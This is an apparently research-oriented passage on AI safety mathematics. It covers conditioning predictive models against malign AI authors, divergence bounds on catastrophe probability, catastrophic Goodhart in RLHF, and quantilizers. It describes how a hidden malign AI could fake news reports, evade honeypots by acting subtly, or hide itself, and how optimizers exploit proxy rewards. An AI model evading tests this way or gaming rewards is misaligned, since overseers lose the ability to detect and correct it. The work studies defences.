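| Human pass rate | Odds of AI to human author | Probability of AI author |
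|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that a condition must have some minimum probability to be safe. If the probability that humans would satisfy the condition is lower than the model's prior probability for a malign AI, the AI becomes the more likely author. This minimum depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which may differ from the developer's estimates. For example, a developer who thinks a nuclear war is fairly plausible might ask for research from a world where one has slowed AI progress. If the model has learned enough about international politics to assign such a war an extremely low probability, the request is more dangerous than the developer realizes.

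A prior of one in a million may also be too optimistic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that by the time capable predictors exist, uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could make the prior quite high. If it were 1%, a condition that humans satisfy one time in 100 would make the two explanations about equally likely. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* likewise expected the risk added by filtering to matter less than whether the training distribution was safe in the first place, which would make c a bigger problem than 1/p in the bound.

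The argument also assumes that the model weighs hypotheses about authors in this way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this plausible for models trained only on prediction, but is less sure about models fine-tuned with human feedback. The 1/p bound holds for any base distribution, whether or not this assumption is true, but the 9% figure depends on the model assigning these particular probabilities.

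### Splitting a request

The risk depends on how much a developer asks for in one run. Suppose a research problem has two independent parts, and humans would solve each one time in 1,000. If a single run demands both solutions, humans would succeed one time in a million, which makes the malign AI author 50% likely. Two separate runs have a risk of 0.1% each, or about 0.2% in total. The single run is riskier because demanding both solutions makes human success 1,000 times less likely without making the AI's success any less likely.

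james.lucassen and evhub compare these strategies and find that splitting is not always better, since each extra run brings its own risk from the prior. When the prior is small, splitting reduces the risk only if the human success rates for the two parts add up to less than one. Two parts that humans would each solve 80% of the time are better requested together.

The separate runs also have to be independent of each other. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022) considers asking for five years of future research, then conditioning on that research existing today and asking for five more. The second request describes a world where five years of work appeared overnight, which, according to the post, almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved. Splitting therefore helps much more with problems that researchers can divide into parallel parts than with problems that need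 a long chain of ideas.

Risk can still accumulate over many parallel runs. At 9% per run, ten independent runs would have a 61% chance of including at least one text from the malign author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that the runs may instead be strongly correlated. A model might already encode whether malign AIs are likely to be behind such texts, even though its developers don't know. In that case, nearly all the runs are safe or nearly all are dangerous, and adding more hardly changes the total risk. james.lucassen and evhub, who had raised the question of correlation earlier, note that a manipulative AI would have a reason to hide its presence from the internet. This would keep the model's predictions uncertain from run to run and make the outcomes more independent.

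### Would such an AI always pass?

The calculation assumed a pass rate of nearly 100% for the malign AI. In a comment on james.lucassen and evhub's post, Adam Jermyn pointed out that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The AI has to anticipate what condition people will choose in a different world and arrange events to match. If it guesses correctly with probability g, the odds change by a factor of g/x instead of 1/x. If g is 10%, the AI's probability of being the author falls from 9% to about 1%. If g is lower than x, the probability that humans satisfy the condition by chance, observing the condition makes the AI less likely to be the author.

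Jermyn suggested lowering g on purpose. A developer could prepare ten useful conditions and choose one at random, so the AI would have at most a one-in-ten chance of guessing it. There might even be 1,000 weather patterns that would each push the politics of the imagined world in a helpful direction.

Lucassen replied that choosing a condition at random gains nothing over using a less specific one. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the developer chooses one at random, an AI has a 1/4 chance of guessing it, so the odds of an AI double. The developer could instead condition on one of the four happening. That has a natural probability of 1/2, and an AI could make it happen for certain, so the odds again double. The same holds for any k mutually exclusive conditions with probability x each, because (1/k)/x equals 1/(kx), and kx is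 the probability that one of them happens. Jermyn agreed and concluded that developers should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomization, because more complicated cases might behave differently.

The need to guess also matters more for some tests than for others. An AI would have to guess in advance that developers would demand a certain weather pattern, but it could meet a demand for excellent mathematics by being good at mathematics. So Jermyn's objection gives little reassurance about tests of quality, which are the ones developers most want to use.

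### Designing a test that catastrophes fail

A developer can try to choose a test that catastrophic outputs will fail. By the exact formula, the test reduces the risk per accepted output only if catastrophic outputs pass less often than average. The one-in-1,000 test would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 catastrophic plans. A test of quality is unlikely to do this by itself, so the developer might add a separate safety check.

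Suppose that every catastrophic plan passes the quality test, and that the safety check catches 99% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of other plans. The overall pass rate is then 0.0009, and 1% of catastrophic plans still get through, so the risk is 0.01/0.0009, or about 11, times what it would be without any selection. The check has reduced it from one in a million to about one in 90 million. To bring the risk back to one in a billion, the check would have to catch more than 99.9% of catastrophic plans. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the check on about 3,300 catastrophic examples and find that it caught them all. The base model produces only one per billion drafts, so the developer would have to construct most of the examples artificially, and real catastrophic plans might be harder to catch than these.

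The difficulty is greater with a malign author, because developers can condition only on observations. They can condition on a news report of a ban on AI research, but an AI that controls the news can fabricate the report. A useful test therefore has to involve something the AI can't fake or wouldn't want to do.

*Conditioning Generative Models* proposes "honeypots", prompts that use what an AI would want to get it to reveal itself. One describes a country whose leaders have promised military control to any superhuman AI that helps them destroy an enemy. An AI seeking power should reveal itself to accept the offer, and the developer can then reject that run. The post also points out a basic weakness, which is that an AI could commit itself to acting only in subtle ways, such as steering human culture towards its goals over a million years. It would then decline the offer and pass the test.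 Honeypots could therefore remove crude malign authors while the pass rate of subtle ones stays close to 100%.

Another approach makes such an AI less likely to arise. *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* suggests conditioning on the United States banning exports of designs for AI chips, which would delay chip production while companies built new factories at home. This helps only against an AI that doesn't exist yet in the imagined world, since an existing one could stage the ban. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to such an AI already existing and 20% to one appearing within the period of interest. Suppose also that the ban has a natural probability of 1% and would lower the 20% to 1%. Conditioning on the ban then raises the risk from an existing AI to about 0.01%, but because the later risk was so much larger, the total still falls from 20% to about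 1%.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) proposes adding descriptions that make deceptive authors less likely, such as saying that the author is highly sceptical that the world is a simulation. It notes that each additional condition can move the imagined world further from the one the model learned about. By the exact formula, a description helps only if deceptive authors would fit it less often than honest ones. An AI that can pretend to be sceptical would fit this one every time, so adding it would raise the probability that the author is such an AI.

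*Conditioning Predictive Models* also considers an approach that accepts that the author may be malign but requires the output to be a proof that a computer can check. If no valid proof could do harm, C and A would have no outputs in common and the risk would be zero. The paper says this approach is unlikely to work well, because people don't know how to formally verify most of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and the checking system might have flaws that a malign author could exploit.

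The last approach the paper considers is to use a less demanding condition, which raises p instead of lowering the pass rate of catastrophes. A developer could order conditions from most to least probable, measure how much the outputs improve at each step, and stop when the improvement stops. Beyond that point, a stricter condition would increase the possible risk without making the outputs more useful.

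## What does a KL budget alone say about a catastrophe?

If a developer knows only that the altered distribution's KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 6.9 nats, up to 36.5% of the altered model's plans can be catastrophic, even if the base model writes a catastrophic plan only once in a billion. Conditioning on the developer's one-in-1,000 test produces the same divergence, but at most one plan in a million is then catastrophic, because conditioning multiplies the probability of every accepted plan by the same factor of 1,000. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the factors by which plans' probabilities change, so a few of those factors can be enormous.

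### The largest probability that a budget allows

To find the limit, we can ignore everything about a plan except whether it is catastrophic. We replace the density ratio of every catastrophic plan with the average ratio among catastrophic plans under the base distribution, and the ratio of every other plan with the average among those other plans. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) use this replacement in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* to study how much a classifier's error can grow when its data shift. They show that it leaves Q(C) unchanged and never increases the divergence. KL divergence is the average of a convex function of the density ratio, so by Jensen's inequality, evening out the ratios within each group cannot increase it.

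Write q for Q(C). The ratio is now q/c for catastrophic plans and (1 − q)/(1 − c) for the rest, so every distribution within the budget satisfies

q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)) ≤ K.

The left side is the minimum divergence needed to raise an event's probability from c to q. The same formula applies to a model that passes a test only part of the time. If c is one in a billion and K is 6.9 nats, the largest q that satisfies the inequality is 0.365.

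Separating the logarithms gives a simpler bound. The left side equals

q ln(1/c) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − c)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it. The entropy is largest for a fair coin, where it equals ln 2. Therefore q ln(1/c) ≤ K + ln 2, or

Q(C) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/c).

In the example this is (6.91 + 0.69)/20.72, or 0.367, very close to the exact limit of 0.365.

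The mixture known as Jeffrey conditioning reaches the exact limit, with catastrophic plans making up 36.5% of its output. These plans are now 365 million times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 365 million is only 19.7, which adds 7.2 nats to the KL divergence after weighting by 0.365. The other plans have a density ratio of 0.635 and contribute −0.3 nats, for a total of 6.9. A developer who carried out one plan per second would meet a catastrophic one every 2.7 seconds on average, instead of every 32 years.

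If the budget reaches ln(1/c), which is 20.7 nats here, catastrophe can become certain. The base distribution conditioned on C has exactly that divergence.

Making the catastrophe rarer under the base distribution helps little. If its base probability were a million times lower, at one in 10^15, a budget of 6.9 nats would still allow a 21.5% probability of catastrophe. To keep that probability below 1% with the same budget, the base model would have to produce a catastrophic plan less than once in about 10^302 attempts.

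### Budgets on other divergences

If r(x) is the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), the Rényi divergence of order 2 is D_2 = ln Σ P(x) r(x)². Hölder's inequality, which for order 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then bounds the probability of catastrophe:

Q(C) = Σ P(x) r(x), summed over x in C, ≤ (Σ P(x), summed over x in C)^(1/2) × (Σ P(x) r(x)²)^(1/2) = (c e^(D_2))^(1/2).

If D_2 is at most 6.9 nats, Q(C) is at most the square root of 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in 1,000. For a general order α above 1, the same inequality gives

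Q(C) ≤ (c e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

The exponent is 1/2 at order 2 and 2/3 at order 3, where the limit falls to one in 10,000. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent approaches 1 and the result becomes c times the largest density ratio, which is the 1/p bound when Q comes from conditioning. As the order approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the inequality reduces to the fact that a probability can't exceed one. This is why the bound for KL divergence needed a separate argument and depends on c only through its logarithm.

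The next table gives the largest probability of catastrophe that each kind of budget permits when the base probability is one in a billion.

| Budget in nats | KL divergence | Order-2 divergence | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 315,000 | 1.01 in a billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | 1 in 24,000 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 6.9 | 36.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 52% | 0.47% | 1 in 45,000 |
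| 20 | 97% | 70% | 49% |
| 20.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bound reaches certainty at the same budget in all three columns, because conditioning on C has the same divergence at every order, but the columns differ greatly at smaller budgets. To limit the probability of catastrophe to at most one in a million, the developer could allow a max-divergence of 6.9 nats, an order-2 divergence of about 0.001 nats, or a KL divergence of about 0.000006 nats. The KL budget has to be more than a million times smaller than the divergence of a test that gives the same protection.

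Statisticians often use the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1 under the base distribution. It is equivalent to the order-2 divergence, since D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for a given χ², the largest possible Q(C) is c + √(χ² c(1 − c)), capped at 1. An order-2 budget of 6.9 nats corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 999, for which the formula gives 0.0009995, so the bound from Hölder's inequality is nearly exact here.

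Their paper also compares how an event's largest possible probability shrinks as its original probability c falls and the budget K stays fixed. With KL divergence, it shrinks only like K/ln(1/c). With the chi-squared (order-2) divergence, it shrinks like the square root of c, and with related divergences of higher order it shrinks faster still. If a catastrophe were a million times rarer, the order-2 limit would fall by a factor of 1,000 and the max-divergence limit by a factor of a million, but the KL limit would fall by less than half.

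### Why Pinsker's inequality does not help

Pinsker's inequality is the best-known link between KL divergence and the probabilities of events. It bounds the total variation distance, and therefore the change in any event's probability, by √(K/2). For the running example's budget of 6.9 nats, the bound is 1.86. No probability can change by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information for any budget of 2 nats or more.

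Pinsker's inequality is also weak for small budgets when the event is rare. At 0.01 nats it allows a rise of 7 percentage points, although the true limit is about 0.08%. A developer using it to keep the risk at one in a million would need a budget of about 0.000000000002 nats, three million times smaller than necessary. The inequality is this loose because it has to hold for every event, including those that happen about half the time, which the same divergence can shift much further than rare ones.

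### When a KL budget is enough

Cohen and colleagues claim that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under a base policy (a rule for choosing actions), limiting a proposed policy's KL divergence from it keeps them very unlikely. They argue that KL divergence penalizes making a very improbable action common, even where other measures of distance barely change.

KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation distance to a rare event becoming more likely. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% requires at least 0.15 nats, while raising it from 1% to 2% requires only 0.004. Total variation distance is practically the same for both changes. But in the running example, a model could make the one-in-a-billion event happen 1% of the time using only about 2% of its budget.

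Later in the paper, Cohen and colleagues give a weaker version of the claim, which is correct. If the KL divergence is finite, outcomes that are impossible under the base policy remain impossible. But a standard language model gives every token a positive probability, so few catastrophes that it could write out are strictly impossible.

For outcomes that are merely unlikely, the claim holds only if K is much smaller than ln(1/c). A budget of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of the one-in-a-billion catastrophe below 0.7%. Many people would call that unlikely, but it is almost seven million times the original probability. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats in the paper's own experiments would let the probability rise to 52% and 97%, respectively.

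Some uses of KL divergence do satisfy this condition. Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2015), in *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors*, study an algorithm that finds groups of closely connected members in a network. On networks from a standard random model, it fails with probability at most 2e^(−ηm), where m is the expected number of connections and η is a constant. They show that if the real networks come from a distribution whose KL divergence from the standard one is at most λm, the failure probability is at most 2λ/η. If λ is η/200, this is 1%. In a large network, the failure probability can stay this low even when the divergence is thousands of nats, because failure is exponentially rare under the standard model.

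Their proof uses a looser form of the event bound. With K in bits, Q(C) is at most the larger of e√(2c) and 2K/(1 + log₂(1/c)). In the running example the second is larger, at about 0.645, compared with the exact bound of 0.365.

A safety argument could work the same way if catastrophes were as rare as failures of this algorithm. But the natural logarithm of one billion is only 20.7, and an imitator of humans is unlikely to cause catastrophes exponentially less often than its demonstrators do.

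### Heavy tails and small budgets

Developers train models to score highly on imperfect measures of quality, so the worst-case mixture may be relevant even though they don't train models to be catastrophic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from human judgments, and the language model then learns to earn high reward, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model. Developers hope the penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model.

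*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL budget alone implies about catastrophe. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The results depend on how quickly the probabilities of extreme values fall. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a common example of heavy tails, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

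Their first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some distribution within the budget has a mean above the target. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to a/t, for some constant a, and leaves the relative odds of scores on each side of t unchanged. This is the same kind of mixture as the one above, with "the score exceeds t" as the event.

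The new scores above t contribute at least (a/t) × t = a to the mean. If F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about (a/t) ln(1/F(t)) for large t. With heavy tails, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises, while the mean still increases by at least a.

Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t of at least 1, so its mean is 1.5. Raising the probability of scores above one million from 10^(−18) to one in 10,000 brings the mean to about 151, with a divergence of only 0.003 nats. Raising the probability of scores above one billion to one in 10 million instead gives the same mean with a divergence of 0.0000045 nats.

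The theorem also applies to harm instead of reward. If the harm from a plan has this distribution, a model within a KL divergence of 0.003 nats of the base model can do a hundred times as much expected harm. If the max-divergence were limited to 0.003 nats, expected harm could rise by only 0.3%, by the earlier argument for the 1/p bound.

This cannot happen when the original distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a bounded KL divergence then implies a bounded mean, and that the change in the mean goes to zero along with the divergence. For a normal distribution, a budget of K nats can raise the mean score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for a budget of 6.9 nats and 0.14 for a budget of 0.01 nats.

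A third theorem extends the first to language models, where the reward depends on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the true value is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high average reward and close to zero KL divergence from the base model, but no better average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing of value, which is milder than a catastrophe in the sense of C.

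The fourth theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. The optimal model's average true value then grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

### Conditioning on a high score

Kwa and colleagues find a similar division when they condition on the reward exceeding a threshold t instead of training with a penalty. Their fifth theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value and has a subexponential distribution (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the base distribution's average as t rises.

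With heavy tails, an extreme total usually comes from one extreme part. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, true values have a standard normal distribution, and a plan passes if its true value plus its error exceeds 1,000. A plan of average quality needs an error of 1,000 to pass. A plan three standard deviations better needs an error of 997, which is only 0.9% more likely. The selected plans therefore almost all have huge errors, and on average they are only 0.003 standard deviations better than unselected ones.

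About one plan in a billion passes this threshold, so for a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance under the original model, the 1/p bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. The developer has lost the bound's protection for almost no improvement in quality.

The sixth theorem covers errors that have very light tails, including normal errors, and are independent of the true value, which has a finite mean and no upper limit. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected plans grows without bound as the selection threshold rises. Suppose the errors and the true values are both standard normal and the threshold is 10. An average plan then needs an error above 10 to pass, while a plan three standard deviations better needs an error above only 7, which makes it more than 100 billion times as likely to pass.

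### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The rewards from the Pythia model looked approximately normal. Starling's had an outlier and heavier tails than a normal distribution, but one statistical estimate was consistent with light tails, so the result was ambiguous. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated, and these rewards were approximately normal. They give more weight to this result because a chat model is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens.

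They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly, because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with a base average of −0.33, and a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2-chat. A model that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2-chat has a KL divergence from it of about 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. Its average reward is only about 0.026 higher. Conditioning on high reward would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence, so this search found no evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

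Llama 2-chat would write this sequence about once in 10^582 attempts, yet a KL budget of 13.35 nats is enough for it to appear in one output out of 100. If the sequence were harmful, its rarity under the base model would offer little protection. A max-divergence budget of the same size would limit its probability to about one in 10^576.

The measurements are also limited because the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and later reward models may have different tails. No distribution over a finite set of texts is strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues treat one as effectively heavy-tailed if it includes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They also infer that the errors are light-tailed because the rewards are. They note that two heavy-tailed parts of the reward could in principle cancel out, but consider this unusual.

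Even with heavy tails, training may not find the worst models. Many models can earn high reward, and Kwa and colleagues think an unbounded reward is more likely to push reward and KL divergence up together than to drive the divergence to zero. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence, which developers often approximate by adjusting the penalty during training. In their toy model, the AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how severe the exploits are. Once the reward is large, it can make the exploits more severe and stay under the cap by giving up quality. They therefore think average true value under such a cap would probably end up near that of the base model.

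### When errors depend on quality

The first three theorems hold however the error relates to the true value, but the last three require the two to be independent. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this condition, and show that some natural weaker conditions are not enough. In their counterexample, the true value V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V.

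Suppose a developer selects outputs with a total of at least 6. About one draw in a billion is an excellent output that reaches 6 without help from errors, while about one in 1,000 is a mediocre output that reaches it through a large error, so nearly all selected outputs are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches zero as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors, but this still contradicts the hope that selection would improve quality without bound.

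Dependence could also explain an earlier result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowered true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They acknowledge other explanations, including that the earlier reward models had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

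*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on extreme values. It models the reward as a weighted sum of a spurious component and the probability that people would find an output acceptable. KL-penalized training then favours outputs partly for their spurious component, and the size of the distortion depends on how that component varies among outputs with the same true acceptability. The paper gives a two-point example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

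### Replacing the KL penalty

One alternative is to keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that researchers training agents on Atari games commonly clip score changes to between −1 and 1. But some true values are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Bounding the reward also doesn't bound the density ratio, so every probability in the KL column of the table remains possible.

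Another option is to apply the divergence to how often two policies visit each state of the world, rather than to their actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose this because small differences between actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues discuss the proposal, but their theorems still apply if developers use KL divergence for this comparison.

The most direct response is to penalize a higher-order divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. It studies sub-Weibull rewards, for which the probability that the reward's absolute value exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. Normal distributions have θ = 2, exponential ones have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For these rewards, the paper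 proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected reward finite, even when the same budget on KL divergence would not.

Hölder's inequality explains why this works. For order 2, the change in the average reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the base distribution times √(χ²). This bound applies to the earlier distribution with tail 1/t³, which isn't sub-Weibull but has a finite standard deviation of about 0.87. A KL budget of 0.003 nats let its mean rise from 1.5 to 151, whereas an order-2 budget of 0.003 nats allows a rise of about 0.05. The distribution with mean 151 has an order-2 divergence of about 23 nats, so an order-2 penalty would have been large even though the KL divergence was tiny.

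Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and on token sequences designed to exploit a reward model. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards compared with a KL penalty and improved the agreement between the training reward and a separate reference reward.

Controlling the average reward is a weaker goal than preventing catastrophes. An order-2 budget of 6.9 nats still allows a one-in-a-billion catastrophe to become a million times more likely, occurring once in 1,000 plans. Developers who want the protection of the 1/p bound need a limit on the largest density ratio, which is hard to confirm from samples alone. If a model's only change is to produce that catastrophe once in 1,000 plans, a developer who inspects 100 plans has a 90% chance of seeing none. In that case, the measured density ratios would all be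 just below 1, and the estimated order-2 divergence would be close to zero instead of 6.9 nats. With exact conditioning, the developer can estimate the largest ratio from the pass rate alone, without having to observe a catastrophic plan.

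## What guarantees have been built on a bounded density ratio?

Researchers have used a bound on the density ratio to prove guarantees in two fields. In AI safety, a quantilizer picks a random output from the highest-scoring part of a trusted base distribution, which limits the harm from errors in the score. In copyright, the definition of near access-freeness limits how much more likely a model can be to reproduce a work than a model trained without that work. Both guarantees bound the probability of a bad event by its probability under a base distribution times a known factor, so they are useful only if the event is rare under that distribution.

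### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, as an alternative to expected utility maximizers, idealized agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market. It ignores whether it causes a crash because its score leaves crashes out, even though its designer cares about them.

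A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution P by a proxy score and samples from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it returns a random output from the best-scoring 10%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it precisely as the distribution in which outputs above a threshold score have probability P(x)/q, outputs below it have probability zero, and the output at the threshold gets the remaining probability. If the threshold falls exactly between two outputs, the quantilizer is P conditioned on scoring in the top fraction q, and its KL divergence and max-divergence from P are both ln(1/q).

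In the earlier planning model, quantilizing with q = 0.30 is the same as conditioning on "not poor". With q = 0.10, the probability of a brilliant plan rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.50, and the probability of a sound plan doubles, from 0.25 to 0.50. This is the same as conditioning on a noisy test that passes every brilliant plan and one sound plan in five. The max-divergence is ln 10, about 2.30 nats, and the KL divergence is 1.50 nats. For any q, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

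When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches an optimizer limited to outputs the base distribution can produce.

### The guarantee and why nothing beats it

Let U(x) be the proxy score of an output x, and let the hidden cost of x be the amount by which U(x) overstates its true value. The designer doesn't know the hidden costs, but assumes that they are never negative and that their average under the base distribution is at most k. Carey justifies the limit on the average by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it. For example, an engineer might forget to write down that plans must not involve bribing the safety inspector, but plans by honest engineers will rarely include a bribe.

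The earlier inequality for expected harm shows that the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most k/q, so its average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy can guarantee more from the same information. If a strategy S has its largest density ratio, 1/q, at some output x*, an adversary could assign x* a hidden cost of k/P(x*) and every other output a hidden cost of zero. The average cost is then exactly k under the base distribution and k × S(x*)/P(x*), or k/q, under S, so S has the same worst case as the quantilizer. S can't have a higher average proxy score either, because the way to maximize that score without giving any output more than P(x)/q is to fill the best-scoring outputs to that limit, which is what a quantilizer does.

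A strategy has no guarantee if it sometimes produces an output that the base distribution never produces, because the average cost under the base distribution doesn't limit the cost of that output. Carey points out that this affects methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. If actions are continuous, like the force on a joint, any exact action has probability zero under the human distribution. Language models give every text a positive probability, but always returning a text whose base probability is 10^(−300) still multiplies its probability by 10^300.

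The theorem does not specify q. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and k is 0.5. The average score of the top fraction q is 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed true value is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

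The best value is q = 0.1. Selecting a hundred times more strictly would gain less than five points of proxy score but put hundreds of points of true value at risk. If k were 50 or more, plain imitation would give the best guarantee. The designer therefore has to estimate k to choose q well, even though k measures what the designer forgot to include in the score.

### Hidden benefits

The guarantee assumes that the proxy score never understates an output's true value. Carey extends it to outputs that may be better than their score by up to c. Adding c to every hidden cost makes all the costs non-negative again, so the same inequality applies, and the guaranteed value falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. In the example with q = 0.1, hidden benefits of up to 10 points lower the guarantee from 90 to zero. Raising q to about 0.46 brings the guarantee back up to 64, which is still better than imitation.

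Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average, as with the plans that lose or gain $10.

Quantilizing is the wrong choice if hidden benefits are unlimited but each output's hidden loss is at most c. An adversary can assign the maximum loss to every output the quantilizer accepts and offset those losses in the average with enormous benefits on outputs it rejects. The quantilizer and a pure optimizer would then both lose c, but the optimizer would have a higher proxy score. Carey proves that in this case either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on c and k. If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

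The theorem lets a single output be arbitrarily costly, provided the average cost stays below k. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee requires a limit on each action's hidden cost, and Adam Jermyn, who wrote the post, doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem instead requires a limit on how much better than its score an output can be. That limit may hold for a narrow task, such as writing a program to a specification. It is harder to defend for an AI whose actions have effects over decades, because ordinary human actions may then have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel on average.

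### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score differs from what the designer wants.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

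Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by hand and shared the work on Hopper with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing dataset of human play. To build each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to train an optimizer on the proxy score.

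The optimizers all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilizers had higher true scores than the optimizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

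These results don't match the theory closely. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applies only to pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score, but quantilizers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. Carey notes that the networks learn from a sample of demonstrations and only approximate the quantilizer. Small samples may explain part of the result, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 examples in Hopper but only four in pinball. The experiments are from 2019 and use small networks and simple games, so they are early evidence.

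Later tests have mostly studied related methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n outputs and approximates a quantilizer. It used up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and looked for ways to stop quality from falling as selection favors responses that the reward model overrates. Its method combines the reward with a penalty on unfamiliar responses. In its experiments, this limited the decline better than several methods that soften or randomize the selection. A bounded density ratio therefore may not be enough to prevent the decline, because errors that are already common can do damage without becoming much more common.

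### Is quantilizing worth the cost?

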